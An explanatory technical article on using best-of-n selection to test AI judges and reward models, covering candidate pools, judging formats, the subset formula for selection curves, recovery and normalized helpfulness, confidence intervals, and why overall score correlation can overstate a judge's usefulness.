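# Best-of-n selection as an inexpensive test of AI judges

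## What best-of-n selection is and why it is used to test judges

Best-of-n selection is a way of getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring answer. Some papers call the procedure reranking or rejection sampling. It also tests the scoring model. If the scores track quality, the selected answers will be better than answers taken at random, and the size of the improvement indicates how closely the scores track quality.

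### One prompt, four answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Suppose a language model tries the problem four times and a second model scores each attempt between 0 and 1. The attempts and scores below are invented.

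| Attempt | Final answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which counts each batch as one dozen | 3 | 0.55 | no |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | yes |
| C, which slips in the division | 8 | 0.60 | no |
| D, which forgets to divide | 96 | 0.10 | no |

Best-of-4 selection returns attempt B. Picking one of the four at random would give a correct answer a quarter of the time. If the second model had given attempt C a score of 0.85, selection would have returned a wrong answer.

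The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing actions. Here an action is a whole answer. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability, written π(y|x).

The model that scores the answers is the judge, a term that covers any model that scores or compares answers. A judge can be an ordinary language model with a grading instruction in its prompt. It can also be a reward model, which learns from preference data to give each answer a single number. To collect such data, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit the reward model so that the difference between its scores predicts the choice, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

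P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a person prefers either answer, and a one-point lead means about a 73 percent chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

A verifier is a judge that assesses whether an answer is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem, marking each one right or wrong by its final number, and training a model to output the probability that a solution is right.

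The score in the table is the proxy score, which the judge under test assigns. The last column shows true quality, the outcome the judge is meant to track. The test depends on keeping the two separate because the judge picks by proxy score and the experimenter grades the pick by true quality.

Checking the final answer is an easy and objective way to measure a solution's true quality, but a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and the answer key may be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain serious errors, yet one of the three examples they print contains such an error. In that example, six people share 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the number drunk and gets 11, so a check against that key would mark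 a correct solution wrong.

Human raters can assess answers that have no answer key, but they are slow and costly. Many experiments therefore use a gold judge, a stronger model whose scores are treated as the true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trains smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. A gold judge can grade as many answers as the experimenter likes, but the results measure agreement with another model, so they apply to people only as far as that model's judgments resemble theirs.

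### Judging a judge by its use

The obvious way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with correct labels, but a new task may not have any. Even where labels exist, overall agreement with them can mislead. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four answers to one prompt with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. That judge may still agree with the labels fairly well across the whole data set if, like the labels, it gives high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones.

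The alternative is to use the judge and see what improves. Someone still has to measure the outcome, but raters can compare two systems' finished answers without grading any of the judge's individual verdicts.

The most direct way to test a judge meant for training other models is to train a model with it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the "ultimate test" of a reward model, but say it is prohibitively expensive. They still ran it on a small scale, training a separate copy of one 8-billion-parameter policy with each of nine reward models. They then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models through Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Cost kept them from including more reward models. Every new judge needs its own training run, and a poor result may reflect badly chosen training settings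 as much as a bad judge.

Selection avoids most of this because it does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates its answers once, and any number of judges can then score the same answers. The remaining work is generating, scoring and grading those answers.

### How a judge's scores train a policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm treats the score as a reward. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the others become less probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The most common algorithm in early work of this kind was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in a single update.

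The method is named after the source of its scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model fitted to people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the preferences or scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this as a way to approximate human evaluation at much lower cost. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often provide the reward.

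Developers rarely let the policy chase the judge's score without restraint. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave their policy this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the reward for answers that the policy has made much more probable than they were at the start. This keeps the policy from collapsing onto one style of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

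The average of that logarithm, over answers that the new policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old one. It measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers has moved from the old one's, in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies are identical. If the old policy gave four answers a probability of one quarter each and the new one always gives the same one of the four, the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

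Selection also shifts the distribution of answers that a user sees, although the policy itself stays the same. Ignoring ties, the KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary samples depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives a distance of 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. The distance grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Researchers often plot selection and training on this scale, though Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how strongly the two methods optimize against a judge.

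Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that best meets this goal has a known form: it multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

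r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels, leaving a formula for human preferences that contains the policy but no separate reward model. Training fits this formula to pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the step is larger when the policy currently ranks the pair incorrectly.

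The pairs can come from people or from a judge. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the dispreferred one. The preferred answers were therefore chosen by best-of-16 selection. The judge scores the answers before training begins, whereas in reinforcement learning it keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes.

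### From improving answers to comparing judges

The modern use of best-of-n with language models goes back to a few OpenAI papers from 2020 and 2021. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of summaries, then used it to train policies to summarize Reddit posts. Reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. They also used best-of-n to get higher-scoring summaries, selecting from as many as 512 samples, and included these summaries in the comparisons that trained later versions of the reward model.

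An appendix to the same paper already uses selection to test automatic metrics. It proposes judging a metric by how good people find the summaries that result from optimizing for it. The paper uses best-of-n for this because the method is simple and depends only on the order of the scores, so metrics with different scales can be compared directly. It compares three reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, for values of n up to 2,048. Selection by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n than selection by any of the reward models, and its best result was much worse than theirs.

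*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used best-of-n selection to improve its final system, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. People preferred the pick to a single answer from the same model 68 percent of the time. With reinforcement learning against the reward model, the preference rate was only 58 percent, and combining the two methods added little to selection alone. To reduce the need for human ratings, the team also trained a second reward model on separate data and used it to grade the selected answers. Its grades predicted human preferences well for n up to 64, but the team expected them to be too high at much larger n.

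Cobbe and colleagues, whose work appeared the same autumn, used best-of-n selection because checking a solution is easier than producing one. Their model wrote 100 solutions to each test problem and a verifier chose one, which raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This is an early example of overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

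These systems paired a policy with a judge to get better answers. Later benchmarks hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Frick and colleagues stored 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts with checkable solutions and measured how often each reward model picked a correct one as the number of available answers grew from 1 to 32. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models, mostly on prompts with one good answer and three bad ones, where choosing at random would score 25 percent.

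*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tests prompted language models in a similar way, using a reranking task, and reports a trade-off between quality and computation. Judges that compare answers in pairs show promise in some domains, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Scoring each answer separately takes far less computation but works much worse. The result of a selection test therefore depends on both the judge and how it gives its verdicts.

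Benchmark designers now look at both uses of a judge. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for instance, compares its ranking of reward models with the results of best-of-n selection and PPO training. Two questions underlie such comparisons. The first is what a selection gain (the rise in true quality over a single random answer) shows about a judge, since the gain also depends on how many answers are available and how much they differ. The second is whether the gain predicts what happens when the same judge supplies the rewards in training. *WebGPT* gives reason to doubt that it does, because the same reward model produced a large improvement through selection and a much smaller one through reinforcement learning.

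## How a selection test is run and scored

A selection test needs a set of prompts, a policy to answer them, a judge, and a measure of true quality. The experimenter samples N answers to each prompt and stores them as that prompt's candidate pool. The judge then ranks the answers in each pool, and a short calculation gives the outcome of best-of-n selection for every n up to N.

### Prompts and candidate pools

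For a fixed total number of answers, using more prompts means using smaller pools. More prompts make the result more reliable for new prompts, while larger pools extend the curve to larger n. Frick and colleagues used pools of 32 answers and drew up to 500 prompts from each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, stored 512 answers to each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Aouad and colleagues used the largest pools of the three, with 8,192 answers to each of only 128 prompts, or about a million answers in total.

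A prompt can't be used to test a judge if the answers in its pool are all right or all wrong, because every choice leads to the same result. Frick and colleagues discarded such prompts and, with some exceptions, those where fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the answers were correct. The lower limit removes cases such as a multiple-choice question that the policy guessed correctly after nonsensical reasoning. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) uses a stricter rule to build training data for judges. Each set of answers must contain at least one correct answer, and at most half may be correct.

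Filtering out prompts whose answers are all equally good changes the size of the reported gain, even though the judge's choices stay the same. If selection raises accuracy by 5 points over 1,000 prompts and 500 of them are filtered out this way, the gain doubles to 10 points. The gain from perfect selection also doubles, so the ratio of the two gains doesn't change.

The answers in a pool usually come from one policy, because that is how people use best-of-n selection. This also makes the test harder. According to *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, a judge can often tell answers from different models apart by style, such as formatting, but answers from one model share most of their style. Frick and colleagues used four policies but kept their answers in separate pools. Landesberg mixed answers from two sizes of Llama model and, for the smaller one, two system prompts. The mixture greatly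 affects the score. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the judge's share of the possible gain from 21 to 67 percent.

A mixed pool also changes what the simulation estimates. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives the example of a pool with four answers from each of two policies. A random subset of this pool can contain answers from both policies, so the result of choosing from it need not match what either policy would achieve in use with the same number of answers.

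### How the judge makes its choice

Separate scoring is the simplest format. The judge scores one answer at a time, so ten answers take ten calls, and the scores rank the whole pool. Reward models normally work this way. Prompted language models can too, but they tend to use few distinct scores. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores about two thirds of the time.

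Ties therefore need a rule, usually to choose at random among the top answers or to average their true quality, which gives the same result in expectation. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, where judges give scores from 1 to 5, also reports the best and worst cases. If three answers share the top score and two of them are correct, the prompt counts as 0 at worst, 2/3 on average and 1 at best. A wide range means that much of the selection is random. Scoring each answer several times and averaging the results can reduce ties. With five scores per answer, Landesberg cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but needed five times as many calls.

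Comparing answers in pairs makes it harder for the judge to avoid choosing. A round-robin compares every answer with every other and selects the one with the most wins. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten answers. Language models often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* runs each comparison twice with the order reversed, which takes 90 calls. An answer that wins both times earns one point. If the verdict changes with the order, each answer earns half a point.

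Each comparison also uses more tokens (the word fragments that models process) than a single score, since it includes two answers. In one of Landesberg's tests, with four answers per prompt and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the six comparisons of a round-robin used 2.4 times as many tokens as four separate scores.

A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons because each one eliminates an answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, run every comparison in both orders and allow a verdict of no preference. They pick the winner at random if the two verdicts conflict. A single bad verdict can eliminate the best answer in the first round, although Guan and Du found that this was rarely a problem.

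A knockout also gives several points on the selection curve without extra judge calls. Each survivor of the first round has won among two answers, and each survivor of the second has won among four. The average quality of the survivors after each round therefore estimates the curve at n = 2, 4, 8 and so on. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) plots accuracy by round this way on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and reports that it rises throughout the tournament.

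In listwise choice, the judge reads all the answers together and names the best one. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a knockout for large pools. Reducing 64 answers to one takes 63 pairwise comparisons in six rounds, but only five listwise choices in two rounds if the judge can read 16 answers at once. On 256 competition mathematics problems, the pairwise and listwise knockouts both reached 72.1 percent accuracy. The amount of text the judge can process limits how many answers it can compare at once. The judge in *GenSelect*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B, has room for 40,960 tokens including its own response, and the paper reports difficulties above about 16 answers even though each solution was shortened to a summary. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), on a winning entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, reports that listwise choice became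 unstable above 32 solutions, when they no longer fit in one prompt.

| Format | Calls for n answers | Calls for 10 answers | Calls for 10 answers, pairs in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | n | 10 | – |
| Round-robin | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 90 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Listwise choice | 1, if all answers fit | 1 | – |

### Simulating selection for every n

To estimate the quality of best-of-n answers, Nakano and colleagues sample one pool of N answers and average the best-of-n result over every possible subset of size n. The obvious alternative is to run the procedure many times and average the results. They call this very wasteful because each run uses n answers to produce one data point, and none of those answers are reused for other values of n.

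This average has a simple formula. Sort the answers by judge score from lowest to highest, so that rank 1 is the lowest and rank N the highest. The answer at rank i wins a subset if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Since there are C(N, n) subsets in total, the chance that a random subset selects the answer at rank i is:

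P(rank i is selected) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Multiplying each answer's true quality by this probability and summing gives the expected quality of best-of-n selection for that prompt. The average over prompts is the selection curve. The estimate is unbiased because any n of N independent samples are themselves n independent samples. The formula needs only a sort and a weighted sum, even though a pool of 64 answers has more than 4.4 billion subsets of size 8.

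*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), published the same month as *WebGPT*, derives an equivalent formula with the answers sorted from best to worst. It builds on an earlier estimator for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

In one example, a judge scores a pool of five answers. Ordered from lowest score to highest, their correctness is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The judge ranks the two correct answers above two wrong ones but gives its highest score to a wrong answer. The middle rows of this table show how often each answer is selected.

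| Rank by judge score | Correct? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | no | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Selection curve** | | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Oracle curve** | | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

For n = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The answer at rank 3 wins two of them and the answer at rank 4 wins three, so selection returns a correct answer for five of the ten pairs. As n grows, the subset is more likely to include the wrong answer at the top, which wins whenever it is included.

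The oracle curve shows what a perfect judge would achieve. Oracle selection fails only if every answer in the subset is wrong, which happens for three pairs out of ten. If c of the N answers are correct, the oracle's success rate is 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n).

The estimate gets noisier as n approaches N because the subsets overlap more. At n = N there is only one subset, so each prompt contributes a single selected answer. In the experiment by Aouad and colleagues, the point at n = 8,192 is therefore based on 128 selected answers, although the pools contain a million answers.

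When answers have tied scores, Shah and Li average their selection probabilities. If the answers at ranks 4 and 5 in the example had equal scores, each would be selected half the time at n = 5, and the curve would end at 0.5 instead of 0. Sorting alone would leave tied answers in an arbitrary order, often the order in which they were stored, and the result would depend on that order.

The formula assumes that the judge's ranking of two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are present. Scores given to each answer separately meet this condition. Round-robin results may not, because the answer with the most wins in the whole pool can lose its lead when some of its opponents are removed. The experimenter can still recount the stored verdicts for each subset without calling the judge again, but listwise choices require new calls for each subset.

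### Baselines and normalized scores

A selected answer's quality means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is random choice, whose expected quality is the pool's average, which is also the selection curve's value at n = 1. Oracle selection, which always picks the best answer in the pool, gives the upper limit. Two further baselines show whether the judge is worth its cost.

Greedy decoding always picks the policy's most probable next token, whereas ordinary sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding produces one answer and needs no judge. Greedy answers are often better than sampled ones, so a judge can select better answers than random choice would, and those answers can still be worse than a single greedy answer.

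Majority vote returns the final answer that appears most often in the pool. It doesn't need a judge, but it works only if answers can be matched, as with numbers or multiple-choice options, so it can't be used for essays.

Accuracy varies so much between tasks and policies that raw gains are hard to compare. Recovery expresses the gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

recovery = (judge − random) / (oracle − random)

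Each term is the average true quality under that method of selection, at the same n. Recovery is 0 for random choice and 1 for perfect selection. In the five-answer example, recovery is 1/3 at n = 2, 0 at n = 3 and −2/3 at n = 5, so any report of recovery has to include n.

The results of Toshniwal and colleagues show why recovery should be read alongside majority vote. QwQ-32B solved 60.0 percent of their problems with a single random sample, and oracle selection from 64 samples would have solved 85.2 percent. The recovery column is calculated using these two figures.

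| Method of choosing from 64 answers | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8% | 27% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B judging each answer separately | 69.1% | 36% |
| QwQ-32B choosing listwise | 72.1% | 48% |

The reward model recovers about a quarter of the possible gain, which looks useful until one notices that counting answers does better.

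*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* uses greedy decoding as the zero point instead of random choice. Its measure is normalized helpfulness:

h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Suppose random choice is correct 50 percent of the time, greedy decoding 60 percent, the judge's selections 56 percent and oracle selection 90 percent. Recovery is 6/40, or 0.15, because the judge beats random choice by 6 points out of a possible 40. But h is −4/30, or about −0.13, because the judge falls 4 points below greedy decoding, and the possible gain over greedy decoding is 30 points. Random choice has an h of −10/30, or about −0.33. One of the benchmark's judges, OffsetBias 8B, also does better than random choice but worse than greedy decoding, with an average h of −0.020 against −0.193 for random choice.

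The two measures answer different questions. Recovery shows whether the judge can tell better answers from worse ones, while h shows whether it is worth using at all. Given the h of random choice on the same pools, one can be converted into the other:

recovery = (h − h of random choice) / (1 − h of random choice)

For the numbers above, this is (−0.13 + 0.33)/1.33, or 0.15 again. Both measures become unstable when their denominators are small. If greedy answers are almost as good as the best answers in the pool, a one-point change in the judge's accuracy can change h a lot.

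### Reducing a curve to one number

A benchmark that ranks many judges needs a single score for each. Frick and colleagues compute three from each curve.

- **Maximum:** the highest true quality that the judge reaches at any n. A later decline does not affect it.
- **End score:** the true quality at the largest n. If the curve never falls, this equals the maximum.
- **Error against the oracle:** the squared difference between the quality of the selected answer and that of the best available answer, averaged over all n.

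If answers are either right or wrong, the squared difference is 1 when the judge picks a wrong answer even though a right one was available, and 0 otherwise. The error is then the average gap between the oracle curve and the selection curve.

In the five-answer example, the judge has a maximum of 0.5, an end score of 0 and an error of 0.5. Random choice would give 0.4 on all three measures, so the judge is better than chance on the maximum but worse on the other two. It would be a reasonable choice for best-of-2 selection, but not for someone who plans to sample as many answers as possible.

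### What supplies true quality

Automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, are the cheapest way to measure true quality. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* grades every stored answer once and reuses the grades for all judges. Reusing grades matters most for its open-ended tasks, where GPT models grade the answers and might grade the same answer differently a second time.

Where no check exists, human raters can compare a selected answer with a random answer to the same prompt. If selection has no effect, they will prefer the selected answer half the time. The preference rate measures improvement directly, but it doesn't show how much better a perfect judge would have done, so calculating recovery requires further ratings.

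*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models on questions about images, using GPT-4o as the gold judge. The subset formula turns 64 graded answers per question into a curve. The gold judge must not share the tested judge's mistakes. If both overrate long answers, for example, the tested judge will select longer answers and the gold judge will score them as better. Nakano and colleagues trained their second reward model on separate data to limit this problem.

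*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader can matter. The study compared two ways of getting correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator: having a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, pick the best of 16 images from the original model, or taking one image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. People and two automatic graders then assessed the same 796 images. People found the selected images 5.5 percentage points less accurate than those from the trained model. The gap was almost twice as large with a grader based on object detection, and there was no gap with a second vision-language model.

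The vision-language grader passed more of the selecting model's mistakes, perhaps because it resembled that model. The object detector rejected more of the original model's correct images, perhaps because it resembled the reward used in training. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand. Selection concentrates on the images that a similar model is most likely to misjudge, so a grader's accuracy on random images is not enough.

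Grading the selected answers with the same scores used to select them is even worse. Suppose two answers are equally good and a noisy judge scores each one either a point too high or a point too low at random. The higher of the two scores will be half a point above the true value on average, so selection seems to help when it can't. Shah and Li remove this bias by scoring each answer several times and keeping some scores out of the selection. With three scores per answer, they use two to choose the winner and the third to grade it, then rotate the roles. This gives a fair estimate of the judge's average score for the selected answer, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

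### How many answers need labels

The subset formula requires the true quality of every answer in the pool, so 500 prompts with 32 answers each take 16,000 labels. An automatic check can easily produce that many, and the same labels can be used to test any number of judges.

If people supply the labels, they often need to grade only the selected answers and one random answer per prompt. Measuring the gain at one value of n then takes two labels per prompt, or 1,000 labels for 500 prompts. This saves fewer labels as more judges or values of n are tested, because each newly selected answer needs its own label.

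Oracle selection, recovery and the error against the oracle generally require labels for the whole pool. For right-or-wrong tasks, however, a rater can stop at the first correct answer to a prompt, since one correct answer is enough to show that a perfect judge would have succeeded. In part of Bhatnagar's study, one person per prompt searched the images one at a time for a correct one.

Schweisthal and colleagues developed a method that needs only one labeled answer per prompt, sampled at random from the policy, along with a pool of unlabeled answers. A model first predicts the true quality of every answer, and the subset formula gives the predicted quality of the selected one. The labeled answer then corrects the prediction. Ignoring ties and duplicate answers, the estimate for each prompt is:

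estimate = predicted quality of the selected answer + n F^(n−1) × (label − prediction for the labeled answer)

Here F is the probability that a new answer to the prompt gets a lower judge score than the labeled one. The factor n F^(n−1) is how many times more likely best-of-n selection is to produce the labeled answer than ordinary sampling is. With n = 8, it is close to 8 for an answer near the top of the ranking and only 0.06 for one in the middle. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor. At large n, however, the estimate becomes noisy because almost all of the weight falls on the few labeled answers that rank near the top.

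### Confidence intervals

The prompt is the unit of evidence in a selection test. Answers to the same prompt share its difficulty, and every subset of them is drawn from the same pool, so a million stored answers to 128 prompts provide far fewer than a million independent observations. Shah and Li make the same point about scoring one answer repeatedly.

The standard way to estimate uncertainty is to resample the prompts, a form of bootstrapping. The experimenter draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeps all the answers to each prompt, and repeats the whole calculation on the new set. Landesberg does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. To compare two judges, the experimenter should use the same resampled prompts for both and calculate the difference each time, which cancels out much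 of the variation in prompt difficulty.

Labeling fewer prompts widens the interval. The interval around Landesberg's estimate of recovery was about 4 points wide with labels for all 5,000 prompts and about 12 points wide with labels for a tenth of them.

Picking the best n from the same data introduces another error. The highest point on a measured curve is partly high by luck, so it tends to overstate what the same n will achieve on new prompts. The same error affects the maximum when it is used to summarize a judge. Schweisthal and colleagues calculate confidence bounds that hold for all the tested values of n at once. They then choose the n with the highest lower bound on its improvement over a single answer, and use n = 1 if no lower bound is above zero. Bhatnagar avoided the problem by committing to n = 16, the selecting model and one main test before generating any of the test images.

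## What a selection gain reveals about a judge

A judge affects the selection gain only through how it ranks the answers to each prompt. The policy and the prompts determine how large a gain a good ranking can produce. A small gain, even a precisely estimated one, can therefore come from a bad judge or from a pool of answers that differ little in quality.

### Only the order within a prompt counts

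Best-of-n selection returns the answer with the highest score, however high or low it is. Doubling every score leaves the choice unchanged, and so does adding 10 points to all the scores for one prompt. Landesberg proves more generally that, apart from ties, any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher selects the same answers.

This limits what can be gained from calibration, which rescales a judge's scores to match measured quality. When Landesberg calibrated five judges, the correlation between scores and quality labels across the whole data set rose by about 23 percent on average. Recovery, the judge's share of the possible gain, barely changed, falling by 0.3 percentage points.

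A correlation across the whole data set can even be higher for the worse judge. In this invented example, two judges each score two answers to an easy prompt and two to a hard one.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, first answer | 0.9 | 80 | 60 |
| Easy prompt, second answer | 0.8 | 85 | 40 |
| Hard prompt, first answer | 0.3 | 20 | 60 |
| Hard prompt, second answer | 0.2 | 25 | 40 |

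Judge A's scores have a correlation of 0.97 with true quality because they are high on the easy prompt and low on the hard one, yet judge A picks the worse answer on both prompts. Judge B picks the better answer on both, although its scores have a correlation of only 0.16 with true quality.

The within-prompt correlation avoids this problem. To calculate it, the experimenter subtracts each prompt's average score from its scores and its average quality from its quality values, then correlates what is left. The result is −1 for judge A and 1 for judge B. Judge A could still be useful for other purposes, such as finding prompts that a policy handles badly. Landesberg accepts overall correlation as a measure for judges that compare whole models, since errors on single answers average out over many prompts.

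### A simple model of the gain

Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that quality and judge score are jointly normal, with correlation r. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the prompt's average score. The expected quality of an answer with that score is then:

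E[quality | z] = μ + r σ z

In other words, answers that score one standard deviation above average are, on average, r standard deviations better than average. Selection picks the answer with the largest z among n. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal values, the expected quality of the selected answer is μ + r σ m(n). A random answer has expected quality μ, so:

selection gain = r σ m(n)

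For a perfect judge, r is 1 and the gain is σ m(n). Dividing a judge's gain by the perfect judge's gain leaves r, so in this model recovery equals the within-prompt correlation at every n. The following table applies the formula to a judge with a correlation of 0.3 and answers whose quality has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| n | m(n) | Judge's gain | Oracle gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
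| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 30% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 | 17.7 | 30% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 7.0 | 23.4 | 30% |

In the formula, the correlation r describes the judge's ranking of these answers, σ depends on the policy and the prompt, and the experimenter chooses n. Halving σ, the spread in the answers' quality, halves every judge's gain at the same r. Raising n from 4 to 16 increases the gain by 72 percent, but raising it from 16 to 64 adds only 33 percent.

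r and σ can vary from prompt to prompt. Recovery over the whole test is then an average of the prompts' correlations, weighted by σ. A judge that ranks answers well only on prompts where they hardly differ will have low recovery.

Aouad and colleagues also model quality as independent normal draws. They prove that no method of selection can gain more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence of the selected answers from ordinary samples. For best-of-4, K is 0.64 and the limit is 1.13σ. A perfect judge already gains 1.03σ, so a much larger gain at the same K would require more varied answers. In their experiments, a square-root law of this form that also accounts for the amount of preference data explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the measured gains. This supports the model as a description of averages, but an average over many prompts can follow such a law even if the answers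 to a single prompt are far from normally distributed.

The model is limited because answers that are either right or wrong don't have normally distributed quality, and many judges give tied scores. The formula also assumes that the link between score and quality is just as strong among the highest-scoring answers as among the rest. When that assumption fails, the curve can flatten or even fall at large n, which the formula can't represent.

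### Why overall agreement overstates a judge

Landesberg's main study shows how much overall and within-prompt correlation can differ. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored each answer separately. The data came with quality labels between 0 and 1, which Landesberg treats as stand-ins for true quality.

The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels was 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, and best-of-4 selection recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain (95 percent interval, 18.9 to 23.3). GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers on 31.6 percent of prompts, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

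Most of the variation in this data lies between prompts: 74 percent for the judge's scores and 81 percent for the labels. The overall correlation therefore splits into two parts:

overall r = r between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second part is only 0.06, so about seven eighths of the overall correlation comes from agreement about which prompts received better answers. That agreement does not help in choosing among the answers to one prompt. Landesberg also proves that any overall correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any level of recovery, so neither can be calculated from the other alone.

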